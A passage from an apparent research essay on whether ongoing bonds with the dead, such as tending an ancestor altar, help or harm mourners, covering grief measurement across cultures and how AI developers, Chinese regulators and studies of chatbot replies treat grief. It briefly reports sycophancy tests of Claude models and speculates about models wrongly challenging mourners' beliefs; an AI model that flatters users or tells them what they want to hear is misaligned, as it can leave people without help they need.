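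The second possible explanation for whether a bond helps or harms is how much control the mourner has over it. People bereaved by suicide were distressed when they couldn't control parts of the bond, and Hewson and her co-authors report that mourners often chose their reminders deliberately, while an unwelcome presence could feel threatening. A woman who goes to the altar when she chooses plausibly benefits in a way that a man who can't stop hearing his brother does not. In Tao's survey of 1,078 people in the United States and China, those who attributed events to chance or powerful others had more severe complicated grief, especially in China. This support is indirect, because Tao didn't measure bonds, and a general feeling of powerlessness differs from being unable to stop a particular experience. Going to the altar is also a choice only if the mourner is able to leave it, as C (unwilling)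 implies, and nobody seems to have asked mourners whether they could and then followed them over time.

Field's theory points to a third condition, whether the mourner acknowledges the death. Bereavement Update's *Integrating bereavement theories* (2005) quotes his suggestion that keeping a dead person's belongings may be a way of denying that the loss is permanent. Several results fit the general idea. Hallucinations were associated with more distress than beliefs about an afterlife were, and strong bonds were associated with lasting grief mainly after unexpected deaths. Boelen's weak result for possessions doesn't fit this idea. The Tokyo widows are also a reason not to infer denial from a sense of the dead person's presence.

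In the most relevant large study, Neimeyer, Baldwin and Gillies (2006) found among 506 bereaved Americans that strong bonds predicted greater distress only in people who could make no sense of the loss. Making sense of a death is close to acknowledging it but not the same, since a mother can know that her son is dead and still find his death senseless. The study was also a single survey. Even so, acknowledgement and sense-making have somewhat more support than the other two explanations. Cultural fit has one small study in its favour and a larger one against it, and the evidence for control comes mainly from interviews with mourners.

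### A study that could settle it

Researchers would need to separate the effects of a family's tradition from those of the country it lives in. They could recruit mourners in Vietnam, Vietnamese families in Australia and other Australians, including people in each group who keep no altar. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 between the correlations in two groups, they would need nearly 400 people in each, more than six times as many as Lalande and Bonanno had. They should recruit some participants while a relative is in hospice care, so they can ask about the relationship before the death.

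They would then interview everyone every month or two for at least two years, and measure:

- what people do and experience, including offerings, prayers and other things done for the dead person's sake, with yearning counted only as grief;
- grief, depression and impairment, each on its own scale;
- whether the mourner accepts that the person has died, and whether she can make sense of it;
- whether she can start and stop the practice when she wants, and what the people she lives with think of it;
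- the cause of death, earlier losses, and any treatment.

The list of practices would have to come from mourners. *Influences of religion and culture on continuing bonds* (2009) reports interviews with ten British Muslims of Pakistani origin. One form of bond it found was doing things thought to help the dead, which a scale about comfort and memories would largely miss.

With repeated interviews, researchers could compare each mourner with herself. The closeness of the relationship and the cause of death don't change from month to month, so they couldn't explain why she felt worse in June than in May. An anniversary or an illness still could, so a trial would help too. Nobody could ethically assign people to worship their ancestors or to stop, but therapists could randomly assign willing patients to Shear's grief therapy with or without the imagined conversation with the dead person. That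 would test one kind of bond in people with the disorder, and the repeated interviews would have to cover everyone else.

The partner's theory predicts that after months when a woman in the long study spends more time than usual at the altar, she will grieve harder or manage less well than she otherwise would. If she doesn't, and the same holds for most of the others who keep an altar, he is wrong about what the altar does.

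## Can one standard of healthy grief apply across cultures?

Even if the altar does the woman no harm, her partner could still think she has grieved for longer than is healthy. He would be assuming that one standard of healthy grief applies to both their families. Psychiatrists make a similar assumption when they use the same diagnosis around the world.

The assumption combines three claims that people often argue about as if they were one:

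- People everywhere grieve when someone close to them dies.
- The symptoms of severe grief go together in the same way everywhere, so one questionnaire can measure them.
- The same cut-off separates illness from ordinary grief everywhere.

There is strong evidence that grief is universal. The evidence is mixed on whether its symptoms are the same across cultures, and nobody has yet shown that one cut-off for healthy grief is right for everyone.

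### Grief as a universal reaction

Gouveia draws on Horwitz and Wakefield, who cite the psychologist Paul Ekman's research among the Fore of Papua New Guinea, a people with little outside contact. Ekman and his colleague Wallace Friesen read them brief stories and asked them to choose the photograph of a face that matched each one. In the story for sadness, someone's child or mother had died, and most people picked the face that Western viewers call sad. The story also said that the person felt sad, so the experiment is better evidence about facial expressions than about grief.

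Mourning customs are a poor guide to what people feel. Gouveia notes that Iranians who don't look sorry after a relative's death risk accusations of ill will, especially if they stand to inherit, so a public display can exaggerate grief as well as hide it. The most serious challenge to the idea that grief is universal is probably *Death Without Weeping* (1992), in which the anthropologist Nancy Scheper-Hughes described mothers in a Brazilian shantytown who showed little grief for babies they had thought too weak to live. She believed their calm was real. Marilyn Nations and Linda-Anne Rebhun, who also worked in north-eastern Brazil, thought such mothers were holding back their grief, partly because they believed a mother's tears would wet the wings of her baby, now an angel, and stop it from flying to heaven.

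Even if Scheper-Hughes was right, those mothers may not yet have become attached to their babies. To refute the claim, researchers would have to find a society where people regularly lose someone they are strongly attached to and feel no yearning or distress, even in private. But the claim doesn't help the woman's partner much, because it doesn't specify how long grief should last.

### Do the same symptoms go together?

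A questionnaire can work well in each of two countries and still give scores that aren't comparable between them. Suppose mourners rate how often they think about the dead person, from 0 (never) to 5 (constantly), and we know how severe their grief is on a scale from 0 to 10. In families without an altar, the average answer is 0.3 times the severity. In families that make a daily offering at an altar, the average answer is 2 points higher at the same severity, because the offering itself brings the dead person to mind. If a researcher counts an answer of 3 as a symptom, the average mourner with an altar will reach that cutoff at a severity of about 3.3, but the average mourner without one will reach it only at the maximum of 10.

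Researchers call a questionnaire invariant if it measures the same thing in the same way in different groups, and they usually test this in three steps:

- *Configural invariance:* the same items group together in each population.
- *Metric invariance:* each item rises by the same amount as severity rises. The example passes, since the figure is 0.3 in both groups.
- *Scalar invariance:* people with equally severe grief give the same average answer, whichever group they belong to. The example fails.

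Metric invariance is enough to compare how grief relates to something else, such as sleep, in two countries. Comparing average scores or using a common cut-off also requires scalar invariance.

Grief questionnaires have passed these tests mainly where one would most expect them to. *The International Grief Questionnaire (IGQ)* found no significant difference in structure between British and Irish samples. *Cross-Cultural Validity of the Grief Impairment Scale (GIS)* tested 2,060 bereaved adults in Peru, El Salvador, Ecuador and Colombia. The scale showed configural and metric invariance but not scalar invariance, although a more lenient method found it approximately invariant. These four countries share a language and much else, and the scale measures impairment, which one might expect to vary less between cultures than feelings do.

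Other studies analyse each country separately. Killikelly, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Prolonged grief in African contexts*, gave a questionnaire to 1,730 bereaved young adults in Kenya, Namibia and South Africa. In each country, the answers could reasonably be treated as reflecting a single underlying severity. But everyone answered in English, and the researchers didn't test invariance.

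Rispa Hoyos, Nijborg and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary Evaluation of the Psychometric Properties of the Ukrainian Traumatic Grief Inventory*, studied 198 bereaved Ukrainians. A model with a single severity factor fitted the DSM-5-TR symptoms acceptably but not the ICD-11 symptoms. The item for preoccupation, a core symptom in both manuals, was almost unrelated to the other items. It asked about "intrusive thoughts or images", so the cause may be its wording or what people remember during a war.

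A questionnaire also can't detect symptoms it doesn't cover. *Prolonged Grief Disorder and the Cultural Crisis* (Stelzer, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes a study of Cambodian refugees by Devon Hinton and colleagues. On a standard Western scale, 8% had significant grief-related distress. On a scale developed with Cambodians, which included bodily symptoms, more than 31% had severe distress. The Western scale left out some of the refugees' symptoms, but we can't conclude that it missed 23% of them, because each scale had its own threshold for distress.

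Stelzer and her co-authors also asked Chinese and German-speaking health workers about the ICD-11 criteria. The health workers broadly agreed with the criteria but thought that bodily symptoms were missing and that some items, such as anger, sadness and loss of self, didn't suit Chinese patients. In another comparison, bereaved Chinese parents more often felt that life was empty, while Swiss parents were more preoccupied with their grief.

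*The latent structure of ICD-11 Prolonged Grief* adds that answers to questions about blame, avoidance or accepting a death may depend on local ideas of responsibility and restraint. A son whose family expects him to make sure his father dies well may report a lot of guilt without being more ill than a son who reports none.

Invariance tests can't distinguish more severe grief in one country from a tendency there to give higher answers to every item. *Examination of the New ICD-11 Prolonged Grief Disorder Guidelines* (Killikelly, Merzhvynska and colleagues, 2021) mentions earlier evidence that Chinese participants may overreport some symptoms to make sure they receive care.

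The evidence therefore partly supports the claim that symptoms cluster alike across cultures. Yearning is central to severe grief in both Chinese and Western samples, but the symptoms around it seem to vary. To settle the matter, researchers would have to collect symptoms from mourners in many countries, combine those symptoms in one questionnaire, and test scalar invariance in large samples. Local clinicians would also have to interview participants to judge whether people with the same score were equally unwell.

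### How many people have the disorder?

*Cross-national analysis of the prevalence of prolonged grief disorder* (Comtesse, Smid and colleagues, 2024) combined 34 samples from 16 countries, with 20,347 bereaved people in total. The average rate was 13%, and the samples ranged from 2% in Israel to 35.5% among Chinese parents who had lost their only child. These differences may not show which cultures cope best with death.

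Much of this variation has little to do with culture. The average rate was 5% in studies that used random or quota sampling and 16% in those that relied on volunteers. Two British surveys found rates of 2.4% and 14.4%.

Comtesse and her co-authors also found higher rates in countries less vulnerable to disasters, which tend to be richer. They suggest that where death and hardship are more common, a loss may do less damage to people's assumptions about the world. But older samples had higher rates, and the samples from Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria had average ages of around 30. Those three countries' samples also came from studies with stricter sampling, so the difference may not be cultural.

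The rule for deciding who counts as a case matters at least as much. ICD-11 doesn't specify how many additional symptoms a person needs or how often they must occur, so researchers set their own thresholds. The table shows rates from the same questionnaire under three rules. The strict rule requires one core symptom, one other symptom and impairment, all at least "often". The moderate rule is the same except that "sometimes" is enough. The third requires a core symptom and at least three others "often", but no impairment.

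| Sample | Strict | Moderate | At least three other symptoms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switzerland (214) | 7.0% | 21.5% | 15.9% |
| China (325) | 12.6% | 37.5% | 33.5% |
| Kenya (629) | 9.6% | 23.8% | 10.3% |
| Namibia (586) | 5.3% | 23.4% | 7.1% |
| South Africa (515) | 6.9% | 21.0% | 8.9% |

The moderate rule accepts "sometimes" where the strict rule requires "often", which triples the Swiss rate and more than quadruples the Namibian one. The disorder is nearly twice as common in Kenya as in Namibia under the strict rule, but almost equally common in both under the moderate rule. The Chinese rate is higher than the Swiss rate under both rules, but both studies recruited partly through bereavement forums, so neither sample represents a whole country.

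Stelzer and colleagues found the same problem in 961 Chinese parents who had lost an only child. Depending on the diagnostic rule, 20.9%, 31.5% or 38.7% had the disorder. Comtesse's group found no significant effect of the diagnostic criteria, but they mostly compared different samples, which is a weaker test than applying several rules to the same people.

Clinical interviews don't remove the difficulty either. In *Prolonged grief disorder in an inpatient psychiatric sample*, clinicians interviewed bereaved patients, and about 17% had the disorder under a strict rule, compared with 23% under a moderate one.

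Few of these international rates were calculated using the cultural clause, the diagnosis's main safeguard against cultural bias. *The prevalence of prolonged grief disorder* (Nafarieh, Krüger and colleagues, 2025) examined 81 sets of rules that researchers had used for the ICD-11 diagnosis. Only eight followed ICD-11 without changes, and researchers dropped the cultural clause more often than any other part.

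Researchers still disagree about which studies to combine. In a September letter, *On estimating ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR prolonged grief disorder prevalence*, Eisma (2026) objected that a meta-analysis of people bereaved during the pandemic had included studies that didn't use standard measures of the new diagnoses.

Some researchers have suggested a higher threshold for Chinese mourners. In the five-country study by Killikelly and colleagues, the best cut-off score was 42.5 in China and 37.5 in Switzerland. Killikelly and colleagues chose each cut-off to best predict who met their own strict rule, which was the same in both countries, so the scores don't establish where illness begins.

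To find that out, local clinicians would have to assess mourners without seeing their scores, and researchers would have to follow those mourners to see who stopped functioning, became suicidal or benefited from treatment. A common cut-off would be reasonable if outcomes became sharply worse at about the same score everywhere. But outcomes might worsen gradually, with no natural threshold in any country. *A Systematic Review of Dimensional and Categorical Models of Grief Related Disorders* (2026) calls for research on whether a separate category of disorder adds anything to a measure of severity. If a separate category adds nothing, any cut-off, in Switzerland or in China, is partly a decision about whom to treat.

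### Testing the time and culture requirements

Redican, Shevlin and colleagues (2025), in *Are 'time' and 'culture' useful and necessary diagnostic requirements*, tested whether ICD-11's six-month minimum and cultural clause work. They surveyed 1,012 bereaved adults in the United Kingdom, 1,011 in Ireland and 1,170 in Ontario, with quotas for age, sex and region. Participants thought of their most distressing bereavement, rated five symptoms over the past week and said whether these had caused problems in their lives. They also said whether their grief was worse than their community or culture would normally expect, with "I don't know" as an option.

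Across the three samples, 664 people had enough symptoms and impairment for a diagnosis. About 55% of them said their grief exceeded cultural norms, 21% said it didn't, and 24% didn't know. The share who didn't know was 20.7% in the UK, 25.5% in Ireland and 26.1% in Ontario.

Adding the two requirements reduced the rate of probable disorder from 15.5% to 10.7% in Ireland, from 22.4% to 16.2% in the UK and from 23.9% to 18.5% in Ontario, which are relative falls of 31%, 28% and 23%. The paper gives larger relative falls, but they don't match its own rates. The cultural question accounted for most of the reduction. In Ireland, excluding only the people who answered "no" to it would have lowered the rate to 11.7%, so the time requirement removed one more percentage point.

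Redican and her co-authors let people who answered "I don't know" keep the diagnosis. Requiring a clear "yes" would have lowered the rate by at least another three to five percentage points, to no more than 7.7% in Ireland, 12.4% in the UK and 13.8% in Ontario.

The researchers also asked how long an average person would take to come to terms with various deaths. For an elderly parent, about half of the participants in each country chose two years or less. For a child, most chose more than ten years. The question didn't distinguish disabling grief from ordinary sadness, so we can't use the answers to decide where a diagnosis should begin. But the woman's partner couldn't cite them as evidence of a Western norm that two years is enough, because the participants disagreed.

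Redican's team argue that both requirements may deny a diagnosis to people who are suffering. Their evidence against the time requirement is that people bereaved in the past six months generally weren't much more likely to have the disorder than people bereaved earlier. But only about 4–6% of each sample had been bereaved that recently, and the survey didn't follow anyone over time. In the African study, grief was more severe among people bereaved within the past six months.

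Their evidence on the cultural clause is stronger, since many people can't answer the question it depends on. But without clinical interviews, we don't know whether the people the clause excluded were ill. The three samples also came from English-speaking Western places, where people least need a clause meant to protect them from foreign norms. The researchers suggest that clinicians could still consider culture and timing as guidance.

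### Whose norm should count?

Without the clause, clinicians would apply whatever norm is built into the symptoms and the cut-off. Gouveia cites Joseph Henrich and colleagues, who showed in 2010 that behavioural scientists drew conclusions about human nature from a small, unusual group of mostly Western people. Gouveia also quotes the philosopher Dominic Murphy, who complains that DSM-5 put conditions found in the West in its main text and other people's conditions in an appendix. The critics object that psychiatrists treated a threshold developed mainly in the West as universal and only later began checking it elsewhere. They can make this objection and still accept that people everywhere suffer terribly from grief.

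Universalists can reply that a mother whose grief keeps her from feeding her children needs help in any culture. Some causes of severe grief also look similar across cultures. In Kenya and South Africa, as in Western countries, grief was more severe when the dead person had been close or had died violently. A clinician who is too ready to accept severe grief as part of a patient's culture may leave the patient untreated. In a community that expects widows to grieve for life, for example, a widow could be disabled for ten years without exceeding the norm.

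If the clause stays, someone therefore has to identify the norm. For a migrant, it could be the norm of the country she left, of other migrants or of her new neighbours. In the altar case, an aunt in Vietnam and the partner in Australia might give a clinician opposite answers. If B (impaired) thinks she is ill but her brother says a good daughter would feel this way, the clause includes no rule for deciding which of them speaks for their culture.

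*The Cultural Supplement* (Killikelly and Maercker, 2023) offers clinicians a catalogue of culturally relevant symptoms to use with a standard grief scale. *International Prolonged Grief Disorder Scale Addendum for Refugees and Displaced People (IPGDS-ARD)* (Killikelly, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) adapts the scale for refugees, following two focus groups with health workers and interviews with six Arabic-speaking mourners. These tools, like the cultural interviews some clinicians use, can help a clinician recognise an unfamiliar form of distress, but they give no basis for choosing between an aunt and a partner who disagree about whether someone's grief is healthy.

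The mourner's own view should probably count most, since she knows which customs she lives by. This won't always be enough, because about a quarter of the people in Redican's survey who might have had the disorder couldn't say whether their grief was unusual. A clinician can still ask them what they can no longer do and whether they want help. If B says she can't work and wants to, her relatives' opinion of how a daughter should grieve is a poor reason to withhold treatment.

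### The same argument about secure attachment

Developmental psychologists have a similar disagreement about children. Attachment theory holds that sensitive parents tend to raise secure children, who explore with confidence and later get on well with others. In *Attachment and Culture* (2000), Fred Rothbaum, John Weisz and colleagues argued that this account reflects American ideals. An American mother whom psychologists consider sensitive waits for her child's signals and encourages independence, whereas a Japanese mother may anticipate her child's needs and keep the child close. Japanese parents also value *amae*, depending on another person's indulgence, which an American observer might mistake for insecurity.

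The standard test of attachment may not mean the same thing in both countries. Keiko Takahashi tested 60 infants in Sapporo with Ainsworth's Strange Situation, which briefly separates a baby from its mother, and classified about two thirds as secure. The rest were very upset and hard to console, and none were avoidant. Many Japanese babies then were rarely apart from their mothers, so the separation may have frightened them more than it frightened American babies. If so, two equally secure babies could get different results, just as people with equally severe grief could give different answers in the altar example.

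In 1988, the Dutch psychologist Marinus van IJzendoorn and Pieter Kroonenberg combined nearly 2,000 Strange Situation results from eight countries and found that secure attachment was the most common type overall. Results varied about one and a half times as much within countries as between them. In a 2001 reply, van IJzendoorn and Abraham Sagi argued that Rothbaum and his colleagues had overlooked much of the cross-cultural research.

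Heidi Keller, a German psychologist, renewed the criticism in *Universality Claim of Attachment Theory* (2018). Among Nso farmers in Cameroon, several people share the care of a baby, and mothers value calm children. Hiltrud Otto found that many Nso one-year-olds showed little emotion when an unfamiliar woman picked them up. Someone trained on Western families could easily misread this as avoidance. Keller thinks judging such families by the ideals of the Western middle class is unethical as well as inaccurate.

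Judi Mesman, van IJzendoorn and others have replied that sensitivity can take many forms. A caregiver who quietly feeds or holds a baby as soon as it stirs is responding to the baby's needs, even if she never talks or plays the way a Western psychologist expects. In *Is the Ideal Mother a Sensitive Mother?*, Mesman and colleagues (2016) asked mothers from 26 cultural groups to describe an ideal mother by sorting cards. Their descriptions largely matched experts' picture of a sensitive mother, though less closely among rural and poorer mothers. This counts against the view that sensitivity is only a Western value, though it doesn't show how the mothers behave or what is best for their children.

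Both sides accept that children everywhere form attachments, and Van IJzendoorn and Mesman have good evidence that the secure pattern is widespread. The link between early security and later competence is less well established outside the West. Rothbaum's objection is strongest here, because researchers have to decide what counts as competence. In a fair test, people in each community would define a capable adult, and researchers would then follow children to see whether the secure ones were more likely to become one.

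The disagreement over independence matters for the altar case, although none of these studies was about mourners. Suppose the woman says she never makes a big decision without first asking her mother at the altar. A therapist might think she is too dependent, while her aunt might think she is showing proper respect. Before agreeing with either, a chatbot could ask what happens when she has to decide something away from home.

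## What AI developers, regulators and current models assume

The rules that a chatbot follows in emotional conversations come mainly from its developer, and in China they now also come from the government. Both worried mostly about users becoming attached to the chatbot, but their rules can also influence how it answers the separate question of whether a mourner should stay attached to a dead parent.

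### OpenAI's rules on emotional reliance

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) explains how the company retrained ChatGPT's default model to deal better with distressed users. The company builds guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe the features of a sensitive conversation and the replies it does and doesn't want. The guides cover psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped, for example by writing ideal replies, rating the model's replies or advising on the approach.

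OpenAI worries about users who seem to be attached only to the model, and who neglect other people, their own wellbeing or their obligations because of it. It estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of heightened attachment. In its example, a user would rather talk to AI than to real people. In the recommended reply, ChatGPT is friendly but explains that it is there to add to what people offer, not to replace them, and ends by asking what makes these conversations feel easier.

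Other language models do much of the grading in OpenAI's safety tests. According to the company's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), they check each reply for content that OpenAI's policies disallow, and the score is the proportion of replies that pass. On emotional reliance, the score rose from 0.507 for the August version of GPT-5 to 0.976 for the October version. The low starting point is partly explained by the test's design, since OpenAI built it around cases that its existing models handled badly.

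A score of 0.976 also doesn't mean that clinicians would approve of nearly every reply. When OpenAI's clinicians judged whether replies were desirable, they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. Two raters who each approved of a random half of the replies would agree 50% of the time. OpenAI's raters also all came from the health professions. A panel that included monks, priests and elderly relatives would probably have disagreed more, at least about replies involving an altar.

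At the same time, OpenAI updated its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. Among other goals, the update made more explicit that the models should support and respect users' real-world relationships and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be related to mental or emotional distress.

### How the rules could misfire at the altar

The woman in version A (well) has asked ChatGPT one question and doesn't rely on it. Anyone who applied OpenAI's definition carefully would see that the definition has nothing to do with her mother.

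A model that had learned to treat strong ties to anyone who can't be physically present as suspect might be less careful. It could suggest that A tell a friend about her day instead, although she hasn't said she is lonely.

Respect for real-world relationships could also lead the model to side with whoever is alive. In A that is the partner, who wants her to stop the rite, and in C (unwilling) it is the brother, who wants her to continue. The model would give opposite advice about the same rite, and neither answer would be based on what the woman wants. The rule is better read as including the altar, which in many families is part of living relationships because relatives meet there on the anniversary of a death and eat together afterwards. OpenAI's wording is compatible with this reading, but a model would need information about these gatherings to apply it.

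The goal concerning ungrounded beliefs probably carries more risk. In OpenAI's example, a terrified user thinks that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, and the model is meant to tell them plainly that no outside force can do that. This seems right for someone who may be psychotic. But mourners are often distressed too, and most Vietnamese adults say that an ancestor's spirit has helped them. A model that generalised from this example might tell A that her mother can't hear her, even though she didn't ask and neither diagnostic manual requires a clinician to bring it up.

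This is a prediction about how training might generalise, and it could be wrong. Neither of OpenAI's October documents mentions bereavement, so their scores don't show whether the prediction is right. Newer models may also behave differently. OpenAI cautions in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. OpenAI was referring to other risks, but the same caution applies to a model that has passed a test about attachment to chatbots and then talks with a bereaved user who keeps an altar.

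### Anthropic on wellbeing and pushback

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has published an account of how it protects users' wellbeing. It trains Claude by rewarding appropriate replies to sensitive messages. It bases its standard for appropriate replies on people's feedback about how Claude should act and on data that reflect its own thinking about Claude's character, with advice from in-house experts. The company reports tests on suicide and self-harm, on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and on encouraging delusions, but none on grief.

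One sycophancy result is still relevant to mourners. Anthropic had newer models continue a broad set of older conversations from the middle and measured how often the models appropriately changed course. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so 10%. Anthropic thinks this reflects a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku to push back more, which sometimes felt excessive in testing, and had reduced Opus's tendency to do so.

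No single amount of pushback suits every version of the altar case. If B (impaired) says that a good daughter *ought* to be unable to work after two years, a model that simply agrees may leave her without treatment. A model trained to challenge users more might help B, but it might also question A's beliefs about her mother. A more promising skill is acknowledging users' beliefs without reinforcing them. Anthropic attributes part of its recent models' improvement in long conversations about suicide to their being better at this. With A, that would mean talking about her mother as she does, without claiming to know where her mother is.

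Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets out the character and values the company wants the model to have. Anthropic accepts reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. It wants Claude to provide emotional support to people who turn to it, while caring that they have other good sources of support. It also wants Claude to help people on their own terms and to be wary of reducing the world's diversity.

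The test of reflection was meant for reliance on Claude, but it would suit bonds with the dead better than a preference for living company would. A would presumably endorse her mornings at the altar, and C wouldn't. B might endorse hers too, and she could be right, since the rite may not be making her ill. A model would still have to detect that B can't work.

### China's rules on human-like AI

China has binding rules about emotional dependence on AI. On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, which took effect on 15 July. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, described the aim as curbing emotional dependence on AI companions.

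The law firm City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) is a full Japanese translation of China's interim measures on anthropomorphic AI interactive services. Article 8 bars providers from pandering to users so much that they cause emotional dependence or addiction and damage users' real relationships. Article 10 bars them from making it a goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must prominently remind them that they are reading AI output. If a user is clearly about to attempt suicide, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

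Article 14 bans virtual relatives and virtual partners for minors. A draft published in December 2025 would also have barred providers from simulating an elderly user's relatives, or anyone else with a specific relationship to the user (Article 13, in the English translation in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*). The final version has no such ban, but providers must give elderly users guidance, clear warnings and prompt help. The state also encourages the use of these services to keep old people company. When the rules came out, CGTN (2026) reported that an official of the Cyberspace Administration had acknowledged the benefits of AI in elderly care, which may partly explain why the ban was dropped.

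Neither version mentions the dead, but the draft would have affected bereaved people more than most. It covered a simulated husband whether he was alive or dead, and an elderly widow who wants to talk to a simulated relative may well choose her late husband. The final rules allow her to do so, but they bar a bereaved twelve-year-old from having a virtual mother. They don't stop the child from talking to her mother at the family altar. The regulators based the restriction on the user's age and on whether an AI replies, and took no position on whether the living should keep up relationships with the dead.

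The draft also required providers to train their models on data that reflect "excellent traditional Chinese culture", which might have mattered to mourners. Ancestor rites are among the oldest Chinese traditions, so a provider could have taken this as a reason to treat the rites with respect, though officials might not have had them in mind. The final version still requires training data to comply with socialist core values but drops the phrase about traditional culture.

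It is also unclear how many conversations about grief the Measures cover. In February, Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that the draft's impact would depend on whether it applied only to AI companions or to almost all chatbots. The final rules seem narrower. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they apply to services that simulate a human personality and provide ongoing emotional interaction, but not to customer service, question-answering and work assistants that don't. They would probably cover someone in China who told a companion app about a dead parent every evening, but probably not someone who asked a general-purpose chatbot a single question about an altar.

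OpenAI and the Chinese regulators both test for an unhealthy bond with a chatbot by looking for harm to the rest of the user's life, especially to relationships with other people. This resembles the impairment requirement for prolonged grief disorder. A model that applied the whole test to a bond with the dead would judge A correctly, because her work and friendships haven't suffered.

### Claude on honouring the dead in six languages

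Written rules are a limited guide to what a model does, so it helps to look at actual replies. For *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), Camelia Baluta put the same 12 questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in English, French, Romanian, Spanish, Italian and German, three times each. Baluta is a language assessor who works in all six languages. One question asked for meaningful ways to honour an elderly relative who had died.

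None of the replies named the customs she would expect a Romanian to mention, such as the *parastas* (an Orthodox memorial service), the *pomană* (food or goods given away in memory of the dead) and *coliva* (a sweet dish of boiled wheat). She found that the Romanian replies read like translations of an English template. Still, they began with telling neighbours, friends and former colleagues about the death, and put the dead person's faith first when discussing the ceremony, while the German replies began with preserving personal memories and placed religion in the middle of a list.

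Claude could produce local detail in both German and Romanian on other subjects, but it didn't do so for mourning. When asked about emotional support, it gave the number of a national crisis line only in German. When Baluta asked for a description of a rainy city, a Romanian reply compared the umbrellas to mushrooms coming up after rain, which she considers a distinctly Romanian image.

There are several reasons not to make too much of this:

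- Baluta had only three Romanian replies to this question. If Claude mentioned one of the customs in 63% of such replies, there would still be about a 5% chance of getting three in a row without one.
- She was the only person who judged the replies, and she studied one model during one week.
- The question didn't mention religion. Many Romanians are Orthodox but some are Catholic, Protestant or not religious, and a model that inferred a user's rites from her language would make the opposite mistake.
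- Leaving a custom out of a general answer doesn't show that the model lacks knowledge of it. If a user had mentioned a *parastas*, Claude might have discussed it well.

One Romanian reply ended with the advice that the most important thing was for the gesture to be sincere and personalised. Baluta reads this as characteristically Romanian because it is about relationships. The advice also fits the view that people honour the dead to express their own feelings, in whatever way suits them. A family that holds a memorial service on a fixed day, because they believe the dead person's soul needs prayers, may not think a personal touch matters most.

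An earlier study by Shreya Havaldar and colleagues, *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural* (2023), similarly found that models such as ChatGPT reflected Western norms of emotion even when they responded in other languages. But the study didn't cover grief, and the models it tested are now more than three years old.

### Forty-one models and a recent bereavement

There is much better evidence on how models respond to ordinary early grief. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked 41 models from eight developers what they would recommend for people in 19 situations. In one, a person whose spouse had died three weeks earlier was crying, sleeping badly and eating little, but could still manage from day to day. The researchers included this case as a control because it doesn't call for formal treatment.

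They wrote the message in three ways, as if it came from a clinician, a relative or the bereaved person. They sent each version to each model with an open question about what the model would recommend and separate questions about therapy, medication, procedures and apps, and repeated every prompt three times. Another model then listed the treatments in each reply. A treatment counted as recommended unless the reply steered the person away from it, so even a neutral mention counted.

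By that broad definition, 27% of replies to the open and therapy questions recommended Shear's complicated grief therapy. Nobody can qualify for the diagnosis three weeks after a death, but 211 of the 246 replies that mentioned the therapy either made it conditional on the grief persisting or explained that the person didn't need it now.

The wording of the question also made a large difference. Only 6% of replies to the open question recommended the therapy. Since the researchers asked both questions equally often, the share for the therapy question must have been about 48%. The difference was even larger for the meditation app Calm, which appeared in 84% of replies to the question about apps and about 1% of replies to the open one. A mourner who asks which therapy she should have is much more likely to hear about a treatment for disordered grief than one who asks what to do.

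The models more often recommended supportive psychotherapy, in which a therapist mainly listens and encourages. It appeared in 54% of replies to the open and therapy questions. The researchers also had 29 of the models rate a long list of options from −3 (clearly wrong or harmful) to +3 (an excellent first choice). Supportive psychotherapy averaged +2.8 and no psychotherapy +1.8, while complicated grief therapy was almost exactly neutral. So the models rated going without therapy as reasonable, but seeing a supportive therapist as better.

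This is a large and careful study, but the bereaved person in it differs from the woman at the altar. The woman at the altar is two years past her mother's death and has asked about a rite, whereas none of the messages Flathers and colleagues wrote mentions a rite or any continuing relationship with the dead. The messages also suggest the answer. The clinician describes the case as consistent with uncomplicated grief, the relative thinks it looks like normal grief, and the bereaved person writes that it is probably "just grief". A model's agreement may therefore reflect an understanding of grief or only a tendency to agree with the user.

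All the messages were in American English and came from US accounts, and each conversation ended after the first reply. The researchers tested the models without the extra instructions, memory and safety features that a company may add to its consumer chatbot, and all the models predate GPT-6 Astra. These are modest problems for judging whether models can recognise normal grief in its first weeks, but the study provides almost no evidence on whether they carry one culture's view of the dead.

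### Which theory do the models carry?

Current models seem to treat intense grief shortly after a death as normal, while suggesting that the mourner may still benefit from professional support. The evidence for this is fairly good. Treating early grief as normal doesn't show which theory a model follows, because Freud, today's psychiatrists and the continuing-bonds researchers all agree on it. Recommending professional support is more distinctive. Freud considered interference with mourning useless or harmful, and programmes meant to prevent prolonged grief disorder haven't worked, so a model that suggests therapy to every mourner goes beyond the evidence.

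Weaker evidence, mainly from Baluta's 18 replies about honouring the dead, suggests that models present mourning as a personal matter in which people choose whatever gesture feels meaningful. This approach may be ideal for someone who wants ideas for a non-religious memorial, but it fits less well for a daughter who thinks of the incense as something she owes her mother.

Neither study shows whether models favour letting go or keeping a bond. Complicated grief therapy includes an imagined conversation with the dead person, so a model that recommends it isn't necessarily advising the mourner to let go. Baluta's question was based on the assumption that honouring the dead is good. Most current models would probably reassure A, because continuing bonds are now part of mainstream psychology and models were presumably trained on a great deal of it. They may well call the rite a healthy way to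 cope, whatever her own reasons for it.

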